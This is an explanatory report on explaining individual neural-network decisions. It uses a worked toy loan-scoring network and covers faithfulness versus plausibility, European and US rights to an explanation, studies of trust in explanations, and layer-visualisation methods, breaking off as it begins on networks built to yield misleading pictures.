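# Explaining a single neural network decision: which methods can justify it and which only describe the model or the data

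## The question and a small network to test answers on

Explaining a neural network's decision means saying why the network produced a particular output for a particular input. This is part of explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to let people understand and oversee machine learning models. Neural networks are hard to explain because nobody writes their rules. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs fit past examples, and the result is a long calculation with no stated reasons. Researchers have proposed many methods for getting reasons, or something that resembles them, out of this calculation.

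Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loan applications, and an applicant it refuses asks why. The bank could send her a picture of the input pattern that most strongly activates one of the network's hidden layers. It could send a map that shows every customer as a dot, with hers among the dots of people who later defaulted. Or it could send a list of reasons: missed payments and too many recent applications for credit.

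The picture has nothing to do with her, since the bank could have printed it before she applied and would give the next applicant the same one. The map includes her, but the bank can draw it from customer records without running the network, so it may show whom she resembles without showing how the network reached a refusal. The list is a claim about her application and the decision on it. That claim may be false, so she, the bank's reviewers and a regulator all need a way to check it.

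### A network that fits on one line

A network's input is a list of numbers. For a loan decision, each number describes one feature of the applicant. One or more hidden layers of small calculating units sit between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Without any non-linear function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the effect of one feature could never depend on the value of another.

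Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every applicant, while the activations differ from applicant to applicant. Much of the confusion about what a method explains comes from mixing up weights and activations.

In a network of realistic size nobody can follow the arithmetic. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning (2025), puts the count for a single prediction at up to millions of multiplications. The loan network has seven weights that matter and four inputs, each running from 0 to 1:

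- H, short credit history (1 is very short, 0 is long)
- U, card utilisation (how much of the credit limit the applicant is using)
- D, delinquency (a record of missed payments)
- I, recent inquiries (other lenders' recent checks on the applicant's credit file)

Its whole calculation is

score = 4 × ReLU(H + U − 1) + 3 × ReLU(D) + 2.5 × ReLU(I) − 6.

The score is the log-odds of default. If p is the probability that the applicant fails to repay, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 when default is as likely as repayment, positive when it is more likely and negative when it is less likely. The lender refuses the application when the score is positive. Log-odds are convenient because contributions to them add up, unlike contributions to a probability.

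Applicant A has all four inputs at 1:

| Part of the network | Activation for A | Outgoing weight | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(H + U − 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ReLU(D) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(I) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bias | | | −6 |
| **Score** | | | **3.5** |

A score of 3.5 corresponds to a default probability of about 97 per cent, and the lender refuses A.

The effect sizes come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), which examines the notices US lenders must by law send to applicants they refuse. In its example, a short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4 only when they occur together, while delinquency and inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The paper also gives the general refusal rule, that the lender refuses when the predicted probability of default exceeds some threshold.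 The hidden units, the bias of −6 and the threshold of one half were invented here to turn the example into a network with steps to follow, and no bank lends on this formula.

The unit that combines H and U is the only part of the network that does more than add. The sum inside its ReLU is 0 when H is 1 and U is 0, and also when both are 0.5, so in either case the unit adds nothing to the score. When both are 0.75, the activation is 0.5 and the unit adds 2. A short credit history therefore counts against an applicant only to the extent that card use is also high. The other two hidden units pass D and I along, because neither input ever falls below 0.

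### Local explanation and global description

Changing A's short credit history to a long one, by lowering H from 1 to 0 and leaving the other inputs alone, reduces the score by 4, from 3.5 to −0.5, and turns the refusal into an approval. For an applicant whose cards are unused, the same change doesn't affect the score. If 95 of every 100 customers have U at 0 and the other five have it at 1, raising H from 0 to 1 increases the score by 0.2 on average. An analyst could truthfully report that credit history is a minor factor in the bank's lending, but that would not explain A's refusal, in which credit history was decisive.

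The statement about A is a local explanation, an account of why the model gave this output for this input. The average over customers is a global description, an account of what a model or dataset is like in general. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) already treated this distinction as the main way to sort earlier work, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still sorts methods this way. A draft ISO/IEC specification on explainability (2025) also lists local methods, global methods and "data explanation" under separate headings.

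An explanation of a single decision cannot always be turned into an explanation of the whole model, or the reverse. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a loan example in which one applicant's income is enough to explain the decision, because anyone with the same income would very probably get the same decision, whatever their age. Income alone may still be a poor guide to decisions across all applicants if the model's outputs depend on combinations of features. Van der Linden and colleagues pooled explanations of single predictions into a description of the whole model on two text-classification tasks. The explanations came from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input. The pooling formula that LIME's inventors proposed did not reliably represent the model's overall behaviour, and other ways of pooling the same explanations did better. Describing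 the whole model from good local explanations therefore also requires choosing a way to combine them and justifying that choice.

Global descriptions are useful for other purposes. In computational pathology, where models analyze images of tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends them for validating whether a model relies on clinically relevant features across a patient population. A hospital should know that before it buys the system. But if the system flags a patient's scan, a ranking of features across ten thousand other scans cannot show her which features mattered in her own.

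Descriptions of the data are even further from explaining the decision. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) separates claims about a fitted model from claims about the sample it was fitted to, about the wider population, and about the real mechanism that produces the outcomes. "People with short credit histories default more often" is a claim about a population, and it can be true or false regardless of how much the bank's network relied on credit history. The customer map in the refused applicant's envelope also describes only the data, at least when the bank has drawn it from customer records alone.

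### Faithfulness and plausibility

A local explanation can still be wrong. Suppose the bank writes to A, "Your income is too low for a loan of this size." The loan network has no input for income, so this cannot be the reason for its decision, even though most people would accept it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its usual terms for judging explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. One of their examples is a model with an added text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator's output tends to read like something a person would say, because the training rewards that, but nothing ties the text to the model's calculation.

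They considered this dangerous and gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model actually reached it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, or with one poor enough to arouse suspicion. A refused applicant is in a similar position, because a convincing false reason leads her to fix the wrong thing and gives her no cause to dispute the decision.

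Jacovi and Goldberg argued that neither people's opinions of how helpful an explanation is nor improvements in their decisions are evidence that it is faithful. In their thought experiment, a model answers questions about a text, and an explanation system highlights words that supposedly mattered to the answer. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. More generally, they argued that human judgement measures plausibility, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The loan network can serve as a test case because it is a rare exception,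 a model that people can understand completely by working through it by hand.

Recent experiments support this separation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined training methods that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts, meaning features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Two of the methods improved the explanations' plausibility more consistently than their faithfulness (which the paper calls fidelity). A third could make the model less affected by changes in the shortcut and shift its reliance towards the foreground, while the faithfulness score fell. The experiments used a controlled setting with a deliberate shortcut, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere, but they show that a lender cannot infer one property from the other.

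The same paper also cautions that a faithful explanation shows what the model relied on, which may be something it should not rely on. If a lender's network refused people for a bad reason, a faithful explanation would give that reason. People could then criticize the decision, but the explanation would not make it right.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers who look for a counterexample to each method will always find one. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks, and regions of the input or individual inputs. Faithfulness on an individual input matters most when explaining one refused loan, because a method may be more or less accurate for this applicant than it is on average.

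### Three questions for every method

The distinctions so far come down to three questions that anyone can put to the output of an explanation method.

1. **Is it about this input?** Put another applicant in her place and see whether the output could change.
2. **Is it about this model?** Keep the customers, replace the network with one that decides differently, and see whether the output could change.
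3. **Can someone check the claim against the model's behaviour?** Say what the network would have to do for the claim to be false, and then find out whether it does that.

For real networks the checking takes work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. But a good deal goes wrong before anyone reaches a proxy, because the explanation never makes a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a bare list of features can mean that the decision depended on those features, or that those features were enough to produce it. (Formal definitions of faithfulness multiply partly for this reason.)

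In the loan network, one of the two readings can be true while the other is false. Suppose the bank's letter to A gives the reasons for refusal as "short credit history and high card utilisation". A would have got the loan without these two factors, since setting H and U to 0 gives a score of 3 + 2.5 − 6 = −0.5, an approval. But the two factors were not sufficient for a refusal by themselves, since setting D and I to 0 instead gives 4 − 6 = −2, also an approval. The letter's wording fits both claims, so it can't be checked until the bank says which one it is making.

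A check must also be able to show that an explanation is wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) use an experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 as their example of a good check. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that an internal feature representing Texas became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way. Šekrst and Geld contrast this experiment with a technique that turns activations into English sentences and grades each sentence by how well a second network can rebuild the original activation from it. A sentence can score well because it identifies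 the right internal state, but still be wrong about what that state does.

### A large activation that does nothing

Adding a fourth hidden unit to the loan network shows the difference between identifying a state and knowing what it does. The unit marks the applicant's postcode. For A, its activation is 10, ten times that of any other hidden unit, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it has no effect on the output.

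The unit adds 10 × 0 = 0 to the score, so A still scores 3.5 and the lender still refuses. Changing the activation to 0 or 1,000 would not change the score. An analyst who looked only at the hidden layer would find that the postcode stood out most, and might be alarmed, since a postcode can act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The activation shows that the network represents A's postcode, but not whether the postcode counted towards the refusal. Here, the outgoing weight of 0 shows that it did not. In a deep network, a unit affects the output through many later layers, so the analyst would have to change the activation and watch the output.

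*Regional Explanations* proposes a rule that a reliable local method should give no importance to a feature that neither influences the model's output nor is statistically dependent on features that do. The postcode does not influence the output, so if it is also unrelated to the other inputs, the rule gives it an importance of zero. But if missed payments are more common in some postcodes than in others, the rule allows a method to give the postcode a share in A's refusal. That share would reflect a pattern among the bank's customers. It would wrongly describe what the network did with A's application, because the network would have produced 3.5 for the same credit record at any address.

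A regulator could still reasonably care about that pattern. If delinquency and postcode are correlated, the lender will refuse people in some districts more often because of the delinquency input, even though the postcode unit is inert. Establishing this takes many applications. It is a finding about the lender's customers and how its policy affects them, whereas A's own refusal came from the 4, the 3 and the 2.5.

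## What people affected by a decision are owed

When the lender refuses applicant A, at least four people may need to know why: A herself, the bank's caseworker, an auditor who inspects the bank's lending, and the developer who maintains the network. All four ask about the same score of 3.5, but they will use the answer differently, so an explanation that helps one can be useless to another.

A has to decide whether to dispute the refusal or change something before she applies again. To dispute it, she needs to know which facts about her were used in the calculation, because any of them may be wrong. Suppose the missed payments on her file belong to someone else with the same name. Correcting D from 1 to 0 lowers her score from 3.5 to 0.5, which still results in a refusal. If the mistake were instead in the figure for her card use, correcting U from 1 to 0 would reverse the decision. A letter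 that names all four factors is accurate, but she can't work out from it what effect either correction would have.

The caseworker has to decide whether to follow the network's output. Shanklin and colleagues describe a clinician in the same position, who uses an explanation to judge whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. Suppose the caseworker has A's payment records. If the explanation shows that delinquency added 3 to the score, he can compare that entry with the records and find the mistake. If it shows only the largest addition, the 4 from a short history combined with high card use, it gives him no reason to check the delinquency entry.

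An auditor wants to know whether the reasons in the bank's letters are true and whether its lending as a whole is lawful. She needs access to the network, to change inputs and rerun it, and many applications besides A's. Her job also involves global descriptions, which are of little use to A.

Developers often start from a prediction they know is wrong and look for the spurious feature the model relied on. An unfaithful explanation can hide that feature and lead them to fix the wrong thing. No explanation would serve the loan network's developer better than the formula, which shows every weight. But under European law, the bank could not give A the formula alone as an explanation.

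### The European right to the logic of a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 law on personal data, contains the duty that courts have interpreted most. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who face such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the decision's significance and intended consequences for them.

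The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the phrase "the logic involved" on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data it used, and how. Without these requirements, a company could take "the logic involved" to mean the general workings of its scoring system and might send every customer the same page.

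In this report's terms, the Court requires an explanation that is both local and faithful. An account of how credit scoring usually works does not meet that standard, because it leaves out what happened to this customer's data. A convincing account of her case also falls short if it does not match the calculation.

The Court also held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The loan network's formula is exact, but most applicants could not work out from it what counted against them. They would learn even less from a network with millions of weights. An explanation for the person affected therefore has to be both accurate and short enough to use.

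The Court suggested that one way to do this is to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank could write to A, "If you had been using no more than an eighth of your credit limit, with everything else the same, we would have approved the loan." Anyone with access to the network can check this claim. With U at 0.125, the score is 0.5 + 3 + 2.5 − 6 = 0, and the bank refuses only when the score is positive. The Court said that such information "could" be appropriate, so companies may explain themselves in other ways. It did not say which of the many possible changes a company should report, a choice that anyone using a counterfactual method has to make.

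Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. A company that does so must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can therefore compare the customer's short explanation with the full model, even if the customer never sees the model.

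### The SCHUFA rulings

A person can rely on Article 15(1)(h) only if the decision falls under Article 22. That is hard to establish when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores to banks, landlords and other businesses. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), describes how the bank referred refused customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA referred them back, saying that it had supplied only a probability and that the decision was the bank's.

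In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether a contract goes ahead. A refused customer still had to prove how much the score had influenced the bank's decision, without being able to see its internal processes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased that burden on 21 October 2026, in four cases that private individuals had brought against SCHUFA.

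According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their credit scores. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden decided in 2025 that SCHUFA had to tell them how the factors were weighted. The Federal Court of Justice set that decision aside because the Dresden judges had not established whether any of the four had suffered a disadvantage connected with a score. The cases now go back to the Dresden court, which must decide that question.

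Claimants there now only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business turned them down at about the same time. As Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains, the court then presumes that the score was decisive, whereas several higher regional courts had demanded more. SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption.

The rulings also contain an example of an inadequate explanation. In 2023 SCHUFA sent the claimants a table of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and referred them to further information on the internet. The Federal Court considered this insufficient if the claimants turn out to have the right. Such a table restates the output in several units, and a general web page describes how scoring works overall, so neither connects a person's own data with her score.

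Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that the condition lets people examine the calculation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. A right that should let them control how others use their data then only helps them limit the damage. The condition also applies in Austria, where the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) applies Article 15(1)(h) only where there is an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. That can include a third party's decision in which the score played a decisive role.

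When two companies each do part of the work behind a decision, the explanation is also split between them. SCHUFA, which has begun replacing the disputed model with a points score, has no information on people's incomes (dpa-AFX, *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*, 2026). If a bank refuses an applicant based on both SCHUFA's score and its own income check, a faithful explanation of the score covers only part of the refusal. An applicant with a good score may be refused because of their income, and SCHUFA could not tell them so.

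### New rules for consumer credit

For loans, newer rules go further than the GDPR. According to the Austrian parliament, member states had to write Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply those rules from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. She can also give her own view and request a review of the decision.

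Germany went into more detail. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), the German law that carries out the Directive, adds a section on scoring, § 37a, to the country's data protection act. From 20 November 2026, anyone who produces a score of this kind must tell the person concerned, on request and in plain language:

- which of her personal data and which criteria went into the score
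- how the criteria, and categories of criteria, that influence the score most are weighted against one another
- how much her particular score can tell a business about her
- which scores the company has produced and who received them

She can also contest a decision that rests on the score, state her case and have a human decide. Reuters reports that under the new law, people can get the explanation without having been refused a loan or tenancy, which addresses part of Hubrig's criticism for scores in Germany. The law does not change the Federal Court's reading of the GDPR.

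The statutory duty to disclose weightings could refer either to the network's weights or to the amount each factor added to the applicant's score. Applicant B is like A except that she uses a quarter of her credit limit. Her score is 1 + 3 + 2.5 − 6 = 0.5, and the lender refuses her. A list of weights would put short history combined with high card use at the top, because its weight of 4 is the network's largest. In B's score, that combination added only 1, less than delinquency or inquiries. Both lists are true, but only the list of additions is about B, since the list of weights is a global description that every applicant could receive.

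The two lists also don't show B what her refusal depended on. The combination at the bottom of her personal list added only 1 to her score, but it was as decisive as the other factors, because without it her score would have been −0.5 and the lender would have approved the loan.

Section 37a also prohibits scores that use address data, age, sex, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or the sensitive categories of data that the GDPR protects. The remaining data must be demonstrably relevant to the calculation under a recognised statistical method. These rules govern the model, so an inspector could not enforce them by reading letters to individual applicants. Because the loan network's postcode unit affects no score, a court would have to decide whether taking in a postcode counts as using it.

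### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, contains another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

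Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output, which is wider than the GDPR's "solely". If a caseworker considers the network's score and then refuses the loan, the refusal may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the network's output contributed to it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly matters for mixed decisions like this one.

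The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The law firm COBALT (2026) gives recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement and border control as examples. Medical devices are covered by Annex I instead, so a patient whose scan is flagged by a hospital's software may have no claim under Article 86. If a doctor makes the decision, the patient may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR either.

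Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, although the Union postponed much of the Act that July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties attached to them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those on Annex I. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, and the regulation amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that only particular duties and systems have later dates.

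In practice, an applicant may still get little from Article 86 before the end of 2027. The article covers output from a "high-risk" system, and Article 6(2), the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. The text supports a bank's argument that no credit network has that status yet. It also supports an applicant's reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by pointing to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that the legislators did not postpone the right itself.

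A second obstacle could last longer. As amended, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the new starting date. Operators include organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. On this wording, a bank whose credit network was in service before 2 December 2027 could stay outside Article 86 for as long as it made no significant change to the design. COBALT notes that the regulation does not say which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a bank refuses someone credit in the meantime, the GDPR and the consumer credit rules are the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

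### Principal reasons in the United States

Under US law, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons", whatever technology it used to decide. Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the regulatory text and the purposes of the legislation that US lenders, too, have a legal duty to give reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

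Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender therefore has to decide how to select the reasons it lists.

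Under the commentary, a lender may use any of several methods to choose which reasons to report for a credit score. It may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the factors on which she did worst by comparison. The choice of comparison group can change the reasons even though the network and the application stay the same. Suppose delinquency adds 3 to A's score and inquiries add 2.5. If the averages among people who only just passed are 2 and 1, she exceeds them by 1 and 1.5, so inquiries come first in her notice. If the averages among all applicants are 0.3 and 0.5, she exceeds them by 2.7 and 2, so delinquency comes first.

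These methods also assume that each factor contributes its own points. In the loan network, short credit history and card use contribute 4 points only in combination, and comparing averages does not show how to divide those points between them. Lenders that use neural networks need another rule for dividing such points. One US bank has proposed a procedure that ranks possible notices by a type of attribution score.

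Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants accurate principal reasons for an adverse decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, published circulars on how this duty applied to lenders that use complex algorithms, but withdrew them in 2025. The duty still applies, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal a regulation, and a 2026 rule that amended Regulation B left the notice requirement in place. Lenders now have less official advice on how to extract those reasons from a neural network.

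### What the duties demand of a method

The three questions to ask of any method correspond to legal requirements for A's letter. The reasons must concern her own application, because the GDPR and the US notice rules both apply to the decision about her. They must come from the network the bank uses, because they must describe the procedure "actually applied". They must also be specific enough to be proved wrong, so that she can dispute them.

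The need for brevity is harder to satisfy, because the bank has to decide what to leave out. Three reasonable rules for shortening the account of A's refusal lead to three different letters:

| Rule for choosing what to report | What A's letter would name |
|---|---|
| The largest addition to the score | Short history together with high card use, which added 4 |
| A change to one factor that would have reversed the decision | Card use of an eighth of the limit or less, or a sufficiently longer credit history |
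| The fewest factors that guarantee a refusal whatever the others are | Short history and high card use, plus either missed payments or recent inquiries |

All three letters are faithful to the network, and each would help A differently. The letter about a reversing change gives her a change to work towards. The one about guaranteed refusal tells her that clearing up her missed payments would not be enough while her history, card use and inquiries stay as they are. None of the laws prescribes one of these rules. The Court of Justice came closest when it mentioned the effect of changed data, but it left companies free to do otherwise.

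That freedom can work against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work that found that, in legal settings, ambiguity in after-the-fact explanations can let a company choose one that is hard to contest. A bank that expected A to dispute the entry for missed payments could send the letter about the largest addition, which does not mention missed payments. To prevent this, the bank would have to set its rule before it knew who was applying, and state the rule in the letter.

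### Why a satisfied recipient proves little

A bank might try to test its letters by asking customers whether they found them satisfactory. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin have studied how people respond to explanations in court cases. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable decision that a judge or court had made with help from AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

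Explanations raised trust considerably. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal was lower with an explanation. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 5.26 among people with no explanation, 4.46 among those who read about how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation.

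A global description lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, which was 86 per cent of the 0.93-point reduction from a local explanation of the outcome. Faithfulness can't account for either effect, because the participants were imagining their case and had no real decision process to compare with what they read. The researchers attribute the effect to a sense of fair procedure, and above all to respect, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust.

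The researchers regard this as good news for courts, since explanations show people that a court takes their concerns seriously, and respectful treatment does matter to someone who has lost a case. But the Court of Justice requires explanations so that people can understand an automated decision and challenge it, and in this experiment explanations made people less inclined to challenge. That would be harmless if it happened only when the decision was sound. The three groups differed in the explanation they received, not in whether the ruling was correct, so the results do not show whether people with good grounds for an appeal were put off as easily as everybody else. The participants also stated intentions about an imaginary case, and people with something at stake may behave differently.

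Suppose the bank's records give the wrong figure for A's card use, which should be 0. The bank sends her a courteous and accurate letter explaining that its system compares information from her credit file with the repayment records of earlier customers. If she responds as the participants did, she will trust the bank more and be less likely to complain. The letter would do well in a customer survey, but she would still go without a loan that the network would have granted on the correct figure.

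The caseworker's or clinician's confidence in an explanation is no better as evidence than A's. A useful test would give them cases in which the model is wrong and count how many errors they catch with and without the explanation. This would measure whether the explanation helps them, which a hospital or bank has good reason to know. It would not show that the explanation is faithful, since even random highlights helped users in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment.

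## Pictures of what a layer responds to

Besides a letter, the bank could send A a picture of the network's hidden layer. People use the name "layer visualisation" for three procedures that produce such pictures. The first displays the activations that a particular input produces, and is the only one of the three that depends on the applicant. The second searches for the input that would maximise a unit's activation. The third collects the examples in a dataset that activate the unit most.

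### Activations for one applicant

An analyst displays activations by running the network on one input and showing the numbers its units produce. In image classifiers these numbers usually form grids, because a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights (a filter, or channel) at every position of the image. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes a typical display, which stretches a 64 × 64 grid of activations over a 128 × 128 image as a layer of colour. Bright areas mark where the filter was active.

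The loan network has only three hidden activations to display. They are shown here for A and for applicant B, who uses a quarter of her credit limit:

| Hidden unit | A's activation | Added to A's score | B's activation | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(H + U − 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ReLU(D) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU(I) | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The display changes from A to B, so it is about the individual case. But because it leaves out the outgoing weights, A would see three equal bars even though the three units added different amounts to her score. If training had given the first unit an outgoing weight of −4 instead of 4, A's activations would still be 1, 1 and 1, but her score would be −4 + 3 + 2.5 − 6 = −4.5 and the bank would approve the loan. The display would be the same for the refusal and the approval, so it can't explain either decision.

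### Searching for the strongest input

Activation maximisation, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, needs no applicant at all. The analyst fixes the network's weights, picks a unit and looks for the input x that solves

maximise a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty on inputs the analyst considers unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step the analyst calculates the slope of the objective with respect to every input value and moves a small distance η uphill:

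x ← x + η × ∇[a(x) − λR(x)].

The same search works for a whole channel or layer. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the analyst then maximises the sum of that channel's or layer's activations.

For the loan network's first unit, with no penalty and a step of 0.1, a random start of H = 0.6, U = 0.5, D = 0.3 and I = 0.7 gives an activation of 0.1. The slope is 1 for H and U, and 0 for D and I. One step raises H to 0.7 and U to 0.6, which raises the activation to 0.3. After five steps, H, U and the activation have all reached their limit of 1. D and I keep their random starting values of 0.3 and 0.7, which a reader could mistake for part of what the unit responds to. If the start had been H = 0.3 and U = 0.4, no input would have changed, because the ReLU is flat there and every slope is 0.

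A small penalty on the sum of the squared inputs shrinks D and I towards 0, while H and U still climb to 1. The finished picture is an imaginary applicant with a very short history, fully used cards, no missed payments and no recent inquiries. Her score is 4 − 6 = −2, so the bank would lend to her, yet it could give this same picture to every applicant it refuses.

For images the penalties matter much more, since an unrestricted search tends to end in repetitive, unrecognisable patterns. *Learned Features*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, lists several remedies, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step and penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. Some researchers have also used a generative model, trained to produce realistic images, to keep the search among natural-looking pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that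 nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generative model.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah and Schubert, 2017) describes these pictures as "idealized examples of what the network is trying to find". More literally, each picture is an input at which one unit's activation is very high, subject to the penalties the analyst chose. That claim about the unit can be checked, but it doesn't cover A or the unit's effect on her score.

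### Collecting the strongest examples

An analyst can avoid artificial images by running the network on a dataset and keeping the examples that activate the unit most. For the loan network's first unit, these would be customers with short histories and fully used cards. The examples depend only on the network and the dataset, so they are the same whichever applicant the bank refused.

The real examples that activate a unit most can also share properties it does not respond to. If every customer at the top of the list had also missed payments, a reader could conclude that the unit responds to delinquency, although D has no connection to it. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in image models, using features extracted from a layer's activations by a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Two features could be highly active on nearly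 identical images, and in the same regions, while one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

Researchers asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to predict which of two new images would activate a feature more. For one image model's features on photographs of birds, it was right 66.3 per cent of the time when shown the images that activated the feature most, against 50 per cent for guessing. Adding examples with low activations raised this to 73.0 per cent, and adding images reconstructed after the researchers had turned the feature up or down raised it to 74.8 per cent. On general photographs, however, adding the reconstructions to the top examples lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent for the same image model. Because a language model made the predictions, these figures do not show how well people would do.

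The images that activate a unit most also leave out most of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured how its accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for 0.258 per cent of its total effect, roughly nine times the share of 15 average images. Even the top tenth of all images accounted for only 31.42 per cent. One channel had high activations for snow and skiing and lower ones for dog-like animals, which would be hard to guess from its top examples.

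The first unit, which was decisive for B's refusal, had an activation of only 0.25, well inside this neglected range.

### Networks built to produce false pictures

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. The paper shows in two ways that activation maximisation is unreliable in this sense.

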